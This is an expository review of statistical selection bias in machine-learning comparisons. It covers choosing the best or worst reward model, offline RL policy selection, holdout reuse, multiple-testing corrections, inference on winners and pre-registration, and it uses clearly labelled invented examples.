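Papers still differed in their approach in 2025. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensors, used training-domain validation as its main selection rule and added oracle results with a warning that they are not valid for benchmarking. *PEER pressure* (2025) followed earlier work in tuning its settings on the test domain, but also checked its results with validation sets that did not use test-domain data.

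*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends test-domain selection as more realistic, arguing that few people would deploy a model without checking it on some data from its intended setting. This is reasonable if users will have such data. Every method should then be evaluated on it the same number of times, and the final score should come from different data and, ideally, from new training runs.

A selection rule can itself fit the data on which researchers developed it. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) designed a rule after examining the test results of 64 settings on each domain of two image datasets. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the highest ordinary validation accuracy, then picks the one that does best and most consistently when each training domain is left out in turn. Zaveri then tested the rule unchanged on 14 domains from two new datasets, retraining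 each chosen setting with five new seeds.

On average, the frozen rule beat ordinary validation by 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It won on five domains and lost on nine. In 11 of the 14 domains, the winner changed from one seed to another, so a study with a single run per domain could have reported a quite different set of wins. By design, every choice the rule made had scored at least as well as the ordinary choice on the rule's own measure.

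*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) similarly developed part of its rule on one dataset and then fixed it for 360 runs on two others. It described comparisons that depended on later choices as exploratory. Researchers who devise a new rule for choosing the best reward model in advance could likewise design it on one pool of reward models and test it on another.

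### Offline reinforcement learning and the number of policies tested

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past actions and their results, because trying out new policies on a robot or a patient is expensive or dangerous. But the policy depends heavily on the training settings, and researchers often choose these by running each policy in the real or simulated environment. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this contradicts the field's premise. Reporting the best of 30 policies assumes that a user could run all 30 untested policies before choosing one.

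Researchers can sometimes choose a policy using only recorded data. Paine and colleagues ranked policies reliably on several simulated control tasks when they re-estimated each policy's value with a separate algorithm and used training methods that stay close to the recorded behaviour. However, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. They also found that estimated values ranked policies poorly on two Atari games, and they note that most papers still tune their settings in the environment.

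Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, accept that users may be able to test a few policies and propose showing how the result depends on that number. Sort the scores of N trained policies from lowest, V₍₁₎, to highest, V₍N₎. If a user tests B policies drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best score is

$$\hat\theta_B=\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{B}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{B}\right]$$

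The bracket is the probability that the i-th lowest score is the highest of the B draws. Plotting the formula's value against B gives a curve of expected online performance, which requires no training beyond the original search. The table shows their results for five methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

| Method | 1 policy tested | 3 | 8 | 15 | 30 | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
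| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | | | | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 | | 15 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | | | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | | | 12 |

An ordinary results table would compare the best of 30 CQL settings with the best of three for behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and would put CQL 653 points ahead. With three settings tested for each method, behaviour cloning leads by 107 points. CRR and BREMEN also swap places as the number of settings tested grows.

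The same curve could show how the expected best score rises with the number of reward models tried. With the four reward models from the LASeR experiments, a user who trains with one chosen at random can expect a score of 73.6. Training with two different reward models and keeping the better policy raises the expected score to 74.7. Using three raises it to 75.1, so a fourth run would add almost nothing. LASeR scored 76.32 in one run, but it needed access to all four reward models.

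These curves make the selection budget visible but do not remove selection bias, because they treat each score as exact. If all the policies were equally good and the scores were noisy, the curve would still rise. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) separate the scores used for choosing from the score they report. They trained 20 policies per method and simulated a user who has eight of them and runs one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm decides which policy to run next, and the curve shows the long-run average score of the policy that currently looks best. A lucky episode can therefore make a policy look best without raising its reported score.

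Some of the resulting curves fell as the user ran more episodes. On Hopper, Jackson and colleagues traced the dip to what they call distractor policies, which have a mediocre average but occasionally do very well. A single very good episode can rank such a policy above a better, steadier one. None of the ten algorithms they tested was consistently good on all nine datasets. Jackson and colleagues also require researchers to use the same range of settings on every dataset and to count that range as part of the method, since tuning a new range for each task amounts to proposing a new method each time.

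*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied this protocol to a simulated maze. Its method had an expected success rate of 65% after one test episode, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200, while the strongest of three rivals reached 53% with settings tuned for the task. The selection favoured the rival, which makes the method's lead after one episode more convincing, although the result comes from a single task. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) goes further by giving the user a fixed number of interactions to divide between finding a good policy and improving it.

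### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased score only if nobody has used it to make the choices it is meant to check. Suppose someone submits 100 random answer sheets to a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions and sees the score of each. The best sheet will score about 54% by luck. The submitter can do better by reversing every sheet that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote over all 100. The combined sheet will score about 60% on the test but still only 50% on new questions. Each score gives a little information about the test's right answers, and later submissions can combine that information. Researchers do something similar, usually without meaning to, when they revise a method each time they see its results on the reporting questions.

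*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout that reveals less about the held-out data. Researchers never see that data directly. They submit a quantity, such as a policy's accuracy, to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares its average on the open data with its average on the held-out data. If the two averages are close, the algorithm reports only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added.

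The number of queries that Thresholdout can reliably answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers an alternative that can check a wider range of hypotheses and is meant for confirming findings before publication. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mentioned noisy answers like Thresholdout's as an option for DomainBed's oracle, but used the simpler limit of 20 looks.

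The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, protects competition leaderboards. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most of the 100 random submissions would then teach the submitter nothing. For k submissions and n questions, the error in the displayed best score is guaranteed to be at most of the order of

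$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, this error bound is about 23 percentage points. The Ladder may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is too weak to support a claim about a one-point difference. It also covers only the highest score, so researchers who want to name the worst reward model would need a second version that tracks the lowest score.

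Both mechanisms guard against fitting the test questions, but neither can detect a lucky training run.

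## Correcting the comparison when every result has been seen

By the time a reviewer objects to a team's "best reward model", the team may have scored every policy on every question and have no money for new training runs. It can still correct much of the comparison using the results it has.

The simplest repair is to publish the score of every reward model in the pool, for each seed and each benchmark. Readers can then apply any selection rule they like, as they can with the full LASeR scores. Per-question results also let readers compare two policies on the same questions. If a paper prints only a "best" row and a "worst" row, readers can do neither, and they may not know the pool size K, which most corrections need.

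### Matching the test to the claim

Claiming that a new method beats every reward model in the pool requires a different test from claiming that it beats the worst one. Let μ₀ be the new method's true score, and let p_k be the p-value of a one-sided test of whether the method beats reward model k.

To claim that the method beats every reward model, researchers can run all K tests at the usual level α and require every one to reject. They need no correction for the number of tests. If the claim is false, then at least one reward model, say j, is as good as the new method or better, and

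$$P(\text{all } p_k\le\alpha)\;\le\;P(p_j\le\alpha)\;\le\;\alpha$$

The claim that the method beats at least one reward model does need a correction. If it is false, all K reward models are at least as good as the method, and each test is another chance of a lucky rejection. Running each test at level α/K keeps the total risk below α:

$$P(\text{some } p_k\le\alpha/K)\;\le\;\sum_k P(p_k\le\alpha/K)\;\le\;\alpha$$

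A method beats the worst reward model exactly when it beats at least one, so this second rule also covers claims of beating the worst. Neither proof requires the tests to be independent.

Statisticians call the first procedure an intersection-union test and the second a union-intersection test. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrects blog readers who had confused the two names. Laska and Meisner (1989) studied the first procedure for medical treatments in *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best*, calling it the "min test". The intersection-union test also suits the approval of generic drugs, because a generic must be neither much stronger nor much weaker than the original. Berger and Hsu discuss this use in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*.

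An invented example has four reward models, E to H, and two new methods, Mix and Switch. Each has five training runs. Single runs have a known standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the test is large enough to ignore noise from the choice of questions. The difference between two five-run averages therefore has a standard error of 0.51 points. Mix averages 75.0 and Switch averages 74.0.

| Reward model | Five-seed average | p-value for Mix | p-value for Switch |
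|---|---|---|---|
| E | 74.2 | 0.057 | 0.65 |
| F | 73.9 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| G | 73.6 | 0.003 | 0.21 |
| H | 73.1 | 0.0001 | 0.038 |

The results don't show that Mix beats all four baselines, because its p-value against E is just above 0.05. They do show that it beats at least one, since four times its smallest p-value is about 0.0003. Holm's procedure, which multiplies the sorted p-values by 4, 3, 2 and 1, shows that Mix beats F, G and H.

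Reward model H was known to be the worst of the four only after the results were in, so the p-value of 0.038 for Switch's apparent advantage over it needs correcting. Multiplying by four, for the four possible comparisons, gives 0.15. Dunnett's test, which accounts for all four comparisons sharing the same Switch runs, gives 0.11. If all five options were equally good, an uncorrected test against whichever reward model came last would reject the null hypothesis 14% of the time instead of 5%.

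An uncorrected test against the reward model that scored highest in hindsight is safe when all the standard errors are equal. That test then has the largest p-value, so a method that passes it also passes the tests against the other reward models. When the standard errors differ, the test against a lower-scoring but noisier reward model can have the largest p-value, so researchers should still run all K tests.

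The intersection-union test often misses real gains. If a new method is truly one point better than four equally good reward models, and each is run with five seeds, the method has a 63% chance of passing against one reward model named in advance but only a 33% chance of passing against all four. If the method is only as good as the reward models, it passes against all four about 0.3% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. The error rate gets close to 5% only when one reward model is as good as the method and the others are much worse.

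If the researchers report the best of J versions of the new method, they need to use α/J in every test. Gutmann and Maymin (1987) proved in *Is the Selected Population the Best?* that a two-sided test between the top two is enough to support the claim that the top scorer is truly the best. In the example, E would need to lead F by 0.99 points to be declared the best reward model, but it leads by 0.3.

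Testing in a fixed order can avoid the need for the correction. Hsu and Berger (1998) explain in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies* that researchers can run each test at the full significance level if they set the order beforehand and stop at the first failure. This does not work if they choose the order after seeing the scores.

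### Which reward models could be the best

A small lead like E's leaves open which reward model is really the best. Multiple comparisons with the best, a method from Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, gives an interval for each candidate's true lead over the best of the others. With n seeds per candidate, the interval for candidate i is

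$$\big[\min(0,\,D_i-w),\;\max(0,\,D_i+w)\big],\qquad D_i=\bar X_i-\max_{j\ne i}\bar X_j,\qquad w=d\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation between seeds, assumed equal for all candidates, and d is the critical value of Dunnett's test for K−1 one-sided comparisons. *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths* (Finner, Tang and colleagues, 2020) explains why d need not correct for all K(K−1)/2 pairs. The method tests K hypotheses of the form "candidate i is the best". Only one can be true, so the method can wrongly reject at most one, and it only has to correct for the K−1 comparisons within each test.

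In the example, d is 2.06 and w is 1.04 points.

| Reward model | Observed lead over the best of the others | 95% interval for the true lead |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.3 | −0.74 to 1.34 |
| F | −0.3 | −1.34 to 0.74 |
| G | −0.6 | −1.64 to 0.44 |
| H | −1.1 | −2.14 to 0 |

The calculation rules out only H as the best. E could be up to 0.74 points worse than the best of the others, so 20 training runs aren't enough to justify calling it "the best reward model" in a paper. The same calculation with the signs reversed rules out only E as the worst.

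### Intervals for the winner's score

Readers may also want to know how good E really is. Its ordinary 95% interval, 74.2 ± 0.70, does not account for E ranking first out of four.

Simultaneous intervals correct this by making all four intervals wide enough that there is a 95% chance they all contain their true averages. Researchers can calculate them with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by resampling the observed results with replacement. In each round, they resample every reward model's seeds, recompute the averages, and record the largest deviation of any average from its original value, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. With four independent normal scores it is about 2.49, which widens E's interval to 74.2 ± 0.89. These intervals are valid for any selection rule, even an unreported one, because they cover all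 the candidates at once. But they are still centred on the lucky score. A bootstrap over only five seeds also underestimates the standard error by about 11%, so it needs a small-sample correction.

A simpler bootstrap that resamples only the winner's seeds cannot remove the bias, because the resampled averages scatter around the winner's observed score, which already includes its good luck. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, a study of routing prompts among language models, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) warn against keeping the selected model fixed in this way.

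Picking a new winner in every resample works better, but it still undercorrects. The bootstrap correction is calculated as if the observed gaps between candidates were real, and larger gaps produce less selection bias. For two equally good reward models, the average correction is only √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the true bias.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, correct both the estimate and the interval by conditioning on who won. If E won, its score must have been above the runner-up's score r. For a true score μ and a standard error s, the probability that a winner scores at least x is therefore

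$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((x-\mu)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((r-\mu)/s\big)}$$

The corrected estimate is the value of μ that makes this probability 50%, so the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The ends of the 95% interval are the values of μ that make the probability 2.5% and 97.5%. In the example, x is 74.2, r is 73.9 and s is 0.36.

| Method | Estimate of E's true score | 95% interval | Width |
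|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.20 | 73.50 to 74.90 | 1.40 |
| Simultaneous | 74.20 | 73.31 to 75.09 | 1.78 |
| Conditional | 74.04 | 72.55 to 74.88 | 2.33 |
| Hybrid | 74.04 | 73.08 to 74.90 | 1.82 |

The conditional interval becomes very wide when the top two scores are close. If F had scored 74.1, the lower limit for E would drop to about 69.5, although no reward model in the pool scored below 73. A narrow win is consistent with a poor candidate scoring unusually well by chance. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows the same weakness in independent tests, where conditioning counts the smallest p-value as significant only if it is below α times the next smallest. With p-values of 0.001 and 0.002, neither is significant at the 5% level under this rule, although the first would easily remain significant after a correction for four tests.

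The hybrid method limits how wide the interval can get by ruling out values of μ outside a very wide simultaneous interval. Andrews and colleagues recommend it as the default. Its 95% guarantee holds on average over all the options that might have won, but not for each particular winner, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out. Researchers who can choose the selection rule can instead add some randomness to the selection itself, as Bakshi, Gao and colleagues do in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026). This gives shorter intervals and still picks nearly as well.

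These corrections change little when the winner is far ahead of the runner-up, as an economics example in *Inference on Winners* shows. A training programme for high-school dropouts ran at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, but a later replication at 12 other sites found an effect of −$1,135. In simulations based on the original data, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time. Yet correcting the San Jose estimate changed it by at most $3, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites. Selection bias therefore does not explain the failed replication.

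In 50 American urban areas, the second application selected neighbourhoods where poor children later earned more. The average advantage of the selected neighbourhoods was 12.25 percentile points of income by the ordinary estimate, 10.27 by the hybrid method and 8.19 by the conditional method. The intervals averaged 1.13, 3.58 and 21.46 points wide, respectively. Both corrections lowered the estimate substantially, but the conditional intervals were too wide to be of much use.

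*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) provides corrected estimates and intervals for low-ranked options, such as the reward model that turned out worst.

### Shrinking scores towards the pool average

Shrinkage moves every score part of the way towards the average of the pool. If the true scores have standard deviation d, the noise has standard deviation τ, and X̄ is the pool average, the shrunken score is

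$$\hat\mu_k=\bar X+\frac{d^2}{d^2+\tau^2}\,(X_k-\bar X)$$

The formula removes the selection bias on average when the true scores are normally distributed and d is known. This is because it gives the best guess of each true score from all the data, which already include the identity of the winner.

Researchers usually have to estimate d by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance of the scores. In the example, the observed variance is 0.22 and the noise variance is 0.128, so the true scores have an estimated variance of 0.092 and the shrinkage factor is 0.42. E falls from 74.2 to 73.9, H rises from 73.1 to 73.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.1 points to less than half a point.

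Four reward models are far too few to estimate this factor well. The 95% interval for the observed variance runs from 0.07 to 3.06, which allows any factor from 0 to 0.96. One terrible reward model can also nearly eliminate the correction. If H had scored 60, the factor would be 0.997, leaving nearly all of the luck in E's estimate. In the neighbourhood application, where the true effects were not normally distributed, simulated 95% intervals based on shrinkage contained the truth between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the urban area. Shrinkage is more useful for dozens of similar reward models than for the usual four or five.

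### A selection-valid interval for the oracle gap

Shihab and colleagues applied simultaneous intervals to the gap between a per-input oracle and the best single language model. Choosing the single model on the test data makes the measured gap too small on average, but an ordinary interval is still invalid because the baseline depends on the data.

The method needs only the number of questions that each model got right and the number that the oracle got right. For a 95% guarantee, the interval for the oracle's accuracy may fail 2.5% of the time, and the K intervals for the individual models share the other 2.5%. The lower limit of the gap is the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit among the models. The upper limit of the gap is the oracle's upper limit minus the highest lower limit among the models.

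They tested eight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 or 300 questions from each of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Oracle | Gap | Ordinary 95% interval | Selection-valid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3 | 97.0 | 9.7 | 6.6 to 13.6 | 1.6 to 18.1 |
| HellaSwag | 65.7 | 93.7 | 28.0 | 23.0 to 33.4 | 16.2 to 39.3 |
| GSM8K | 66.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 | 14.7 to 26.2 | 4.1 to 35.6 |
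| MMLU | 60.7 | 91.3 | 30.7 | 25.5 to 36.2 | 18.1 to 42.6 |

All four gaps remain above zero after correction. In an earlier pilot with four models and 100 or 150 questions per benchmark, the ordinary intervals excluded zero on all three benchmarks tested, but only the HellaSwag gap remained above zero after correction.

The intervals account for choosing the best model, but not for lucky guesses that raise the oracle's score. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the weakest model scored 24% on ARC-Challenge, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. No router could therefore close the whole certified gap.

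Shihab and colleagues also tested whether the best of 11 fixed policies (three routers and eight single models) beats the best single model. The strongest router led by 1.4 to 2.6 points, but the lower limit for the gain was zero on every benchmark. This is weak evidence against routers, because the method compares separate intervals for each policy and does not account for all policies having answered the same questions. On HellaSwag, a router would have needed a lead of about 17 points to push the lower limit above zero. A question-by-question comparison, corrected for the number of policies, could detect much smaller gains.

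The method assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population and that the models are fixed. It could show that four particular trained policies differ, but it could not separate the effect of a reward model from chance variation between training runs.

### BRIDGE and false improvements in model updates

BRIDGE is Sunaryono's procedure for deciding whether to replace a predictive model with the best of many candidates. There are usually 173 candidates, which combine predictions from up to three models and change the threshold for a positive prediction. An update counts as a false improvement if it scores no higher than the current model on separate reference data.

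BRIDGE applies cross-fitting to 1,800 labelled examples. In each of three rounds, it chooses a candidate using two thirds of the examples and scores it on the remaining third. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the 5th percentile of the gain exceeds half a point. Finally, it uses all 1,800 examples to pick the candidate to install.

On 11 datasets not used to develop BRIDGE, 19.1% of the updates accepted by the naive rule, which takes any positive gain, were false improvements, compared with 1.1% of those accepted by BRIDGE. In four other collections, BRIDGE reduced the share from 12.5–25.6% to 0–1.7%. Sunaryono also switched the three components on and off.

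| Rule on the 11 new datasets | False improvements among accepted updates |
|---|---|
| Accept any gain | 19.1% |
| Separate choosing and scoring | 10.8% |
| Require a gain of half a point | 10.2% |
| Require a positive 5th percentile | 7.0% |
| Require a 5th percentile above half a point | 2.7% |
| All three components (BRIDGE) | 1.1% |

Most of the benefit came from rejecting small and uncertain gains. The last two rows do not differ significantly, so separating the choice from the scoring added little once the other two requirements were in place. The selection bias was small, about a third of a point.

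BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions, it accepted about 25 updates that truly gained more than half a point, while the naive rule accepted about 60. Setting aside a third of the 1,800 examples to check the chosen update gave a similar rate of false improvements, 1.3%, but found only 13 of these larger gains. A corrected t-test that repeated the selection in each split found 30 of them, with a false-improvement rate of 2.3%.

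The 5th percentile is only a decision rule and carries no 95% guarantee, because the resampling does not repeat the selection. The gate also became less reliable in one test with many more candidates (11,249 on one collection). Its false-improvement rate there was 3.4%, but the upper bound was 10.3%, above the 10% limit that Sunaryono had set in advance. When the proposed updates came from tuning the models, the gate met the full criterion in only two of 12 tests. All the experiments used tabular data and fairly small models.

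A team could apply the same procedure to stored answers from policies trained with different reward models, but this would not correct for random variation between training runs.

### When each reward model has only one seed

Having only one seed per reward model affects every method in this section. With n seeds for each of K reward models, the usual estimate of seed noise divides by K(n−1), which is zero when n is 1. A bootstrap over one seed draws the same result every time and gives an interval of zero width. The conditional method and shrinkage both need an estimate of seed noise, which cannot be computed from one seed per model.

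Researchers often use the standard error over test questions instead, but this leaves out the training noise. In the earlier four-model example, a test that accounts only for the question noise would wrongly reject about 15% of the time rather than 5%, even against a reward model chosen in advance.

The best substitute is to use a standard deviation from similar experiments and show how the conclusion depends on it. To beat every reward model at the 5% level with one run each, a new method must lead the highest-scoring one by 1.645 × √2 times the standard deviation between seeds. That is 0.9 points if the standard deviation is 0.4, 1.9 points if it is 0.8, and 2.6 points if it is 1.1. These thresholds don't include question noise, and they assume that all the reward models are equally stable. They would be much too low for training that occasionally collapses.

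LASeR's 1.19-point lead over Qwen, the strongest single-model baseline, is large enough if the standard deviation between seeds is below 0.51, as the repeat runs suggest. But question noise alone gives a p-value between about 0.04 and 0.12, depending on how strongly the two policies' errors are correlated, so it is uncertain whether LASeR beats every reward model in its pool.

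## Pre-registering the choice of baselines

Statistical corrections depend on facts that a finished paper may omit, such as how many reward models the researchers tried and when they defined "best". Pre-registration records these facts in a dated document, where researchers state their hypotheses, baselines and planned analysis before they have any results. Readers can later check the paper against that document.

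### What a registered rule fixes and what it leaves open

In the earlier example, four equally good reward models each have a true score of 74.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, and the new method is no better. If two leaderboards rank different reward models first, researchers without a plan could wait for the test scores and then call whichever of those two scored lower "the best reward model".

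| Baseline | When the researchers choose the rule | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| The lower-scoring of two leaderboard picks | After the test | +0.45 |
| First on one named leaderboard | Before | 0.0 |
| Best on the test | Before | −0.8 |
| Worst on the test | Before | +0.8 |
| Best or worst on separate seeds and questions | Before | 0.0 |

Registration removes the 0.45 points that came from choosing the rule late. The 0.8 points remain because the highest test score includes the same luck whether or not the researchers announced that they would report it. An unbiased baseline requires either a registered rule that ignores the final test results or selection on held-out data.

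A registered baseline can also be weak. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran four pre-registered studies of harnesses, the prompts and settings around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The registered baseline in one study was Qwen3-14B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which scored 20.3% on a set of questions about ageing. Two harnesses found by automatic search scored 54.0% and 54.5%, beating the baseline by 34 points, but giving the same answer to every question would have scored 53.9%. Xu and Chen made the comparison with a constant answer a registered hypothesis in their next study.

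Pre-registration also does not protect against faulty measurement. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, fixed the hypotheses and the statistical test before comparing two language models at writing tests that catch bugs. An early analysis found a difference with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, but almost all of that difference came from an output limit that cut off the wordier model's replies. A review of the finished analysis caught the error, and after reruns the registered test found no significant difference. A similar limit in a reward-model study could penalise every policy whose reward model favours long answers.

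Bell and Kampman (2021) point out in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that even a sound plan represents only one of many reasonable combinations of choices. Vaccaro (2026) shows in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* how much such choices can matter in behavioural experiments on language models. She tested for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, under 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis rules, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers can register a set of combinations instead of one, provided they report them all.

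### A registration for a reward-model study

The following plan is invented, but it covers the choices that decide whether a new method appears to beat "the best reward model".

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the reporting questions, the new method scores higher, on average over training runs, than the reward model named as best by the rule below. |
| Pool | The first four reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard on the registration date that have open weights, at most 8 billion parameters and the same base model as the starting policy. The team lists the exact version of each. |
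| Primary score | The unweighted average of five named benchmarks. A published random split assigns 20% of each benchmark's questions to tuning, 40% to selection and 40% to reporting. |
| Best and worst | The reward models whose policies have the highest and lowest averages on the selection questions over five seeds. Leaderboard rank breaks ties. |
| Seeds | Seeds 1 to 5 for selection. Seeds 101 to 110 for reporting, for the new method and the two named reward models. If selection runs with the same reward model have a standard deviation above 1.2 points, reporting uses seeds 101 to 120. |
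| Tuning budget | The same four learning rates for the new method and every reward model, with one run each, compared on the tuning questions. |
| Variants of the new method | One, version 7 of the code. The team tried six earlier versions on the tuning questions and lists their scores. Any later version is exploratory. |
| Threshold | A one-sided Welch t-test on the run averages, at the 5% level. The team reports the lead over the worst reward model without a test. |
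| Failed runs | The team restarts a crashed run once, with the same seed. A policy that finishes training counts, however badly it scores. |
| Deviations | A dated list gives each change, the reason for it and the scores the team had already seen. The paper also gives the result under the original plan where possible. |

The plan takes 70 training runs: 20 for tuning, 20 for selection and 30 for reporting. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, ten reporting seeds give about an 85% chance of detecting a true lead of one point, while five would give about 56%. At a standard deviation of 1.2, twenty seeds would give about an 83% chance of detecting the same lead. The conditional rule for extra seeds follows Vaccaro's advice on staged designs, which lets researchers adapt a study to early results if they register the conditions first.

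The rule for drawing the pool stops the team from quietly leaving out a strong rival. Otterson used a similar rule for two of the five programs in the first experiment, going down a list of the most downloaded Python packages and taking the first two that met every criterion. The other three came from Otterson's own repositories, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Researchers often can't predict which training settings will work. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the range of settings or the tuning procedure instead. The plan therefore lists four learning rates and a way to choose among them.

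The claim is deliberately narrow. A win would show only that the new method beats the reward model named in the selection stage, which may not be the best of the four. To claim that it beats all four, the team would also have to train ten reporting policies with each of the other two and test the method against every reward model. The t-test also doesn't account for chance variation in which questions are in the benchmarks, so a claim about general ability needs an interval that does.

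### Workshops at NeurIPS and a protocol for predictive modelling

Machine-learning researchers first tried a stricter form of pre-registration, with peer review of the plan. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes a small trial in computer vision in 2019, a pilot at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and a full review cycle there in 2021. Authors submitted papers with an argument and an experimental protocol but no results. Reviewers judged the argument and the design, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance.

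The organisers wanted to change what the field rewards. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* argues that researchers try to beat the best published score and leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures. Accepting papers before the results are known removes the incentive to pick a flattering baseline, at least for getting into the workshop.

PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 full papers from the 2020 pilot, on subjects from hand-pose estimation to Atari games. None of the titles mentions reward models. The wider effect seems to have been small. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, saw no sign that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had changed practice.

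*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter procedure without reviewers. Before training, researchers fill in a form covering the question, data, metrics and baselines. After validation but before opening the test data, they fill in a second form covering the final model, any earlier access to the test data and any changes of plan. In a reward-model study with held-out selection, the second form would be a natural place to name the best and worst reward models.

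In a trial of the procedure, six PhD students each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had trouble committing to exact choices and needed reminders. One later decided that a different way of filling in missing values would be better, but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that reused the test data, which could bias the final result if they did not report the reuse.

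All but one of the students saw benefits in the procedure. But the trial had no comparison group working without the forms, so it cannot show how much the forms improved anyone's results. Hofman and colleagues also left out the question about baselines because they did not expect the students to know earlier work on the problem. The trial therefore provides no evidence on how well researchers can commit to a baseline.

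### What outsiders can check in four projects from 2026

Some researchers have used software to enforce their plans. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) studied how small neural networks represent simulated fluid flow. In two of the paper's three studies, the code opened the test data only if the repository contained the unmodified plan and the request came from the final evaluation script. Before opening the data, Modgil also recorded a hash (a short string that changes if the file changes) of every trained network, which makes it hard to later swap in a network that happens to score better.

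The project also shows why new seeds matter. Networks trained with fresh seeds failed one of the second study's registered tests on the sealed data. Networks from the exploratory stage would have passed it, so a team that sealed its questions but reused its old policies would have reported a success.

Otterson put a similar lock on the experiments themselves. The command that starts a run first compares the protocol file with the latest version saved in the repository, and stops if they differ by even one byte. An author can still change the plan by saving a new version, but the change stays in the repository's history. Otterson logged ten numbered amendments and one change to the prompts. For a second experiment, Otterson published the protocol before the program to run it existed.

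*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) reports a ledger of every prediction in a study of how small language models learn grammatical rules and then lose them. Of 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed, and eight received no verdict because a measurement or an experimental change had failed a validity check. Researchers could use this last category to hide failures, so it matters that Li and Sreedhar registered the checks too. A reward-model study could keep a similar ledger, with a line for each reward model and benchmark.

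Xu and Chen published the plans for all four of their studies, but the times at which they froze the first three are recorded only in a private repository. Readers can check that each of these plans matches its published hash, but not when the team wrote it. They registered the fourth study with the Open Science Framework, an independent registry that records the date. In that study, they did not save a required list of prompt hashes before the first run on the replication data. They classified this as a deviation only after seeing the results, and then downgraded all the study's findings from tests to descriptions.

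| Project | What readers can check | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Modgil | The plans and logged changes, and whether the released networks from the last two studies match their hashes | That nobody generated or read the test data outside the sealed code, and what happened in about 70 early pilot runs |
| Otterson | Every saved change to the protocol, and the statistics, which anyone can recompute from the run records | That the log includes every run |
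| Li and Sreedhar | The wording of the predictions, the later amendments and the count of failures | That the dates in the repository are right |
| Xu and Chen | That the published plans match their hashes, and when the team registered the fourth study | When the team froze the first three plans |

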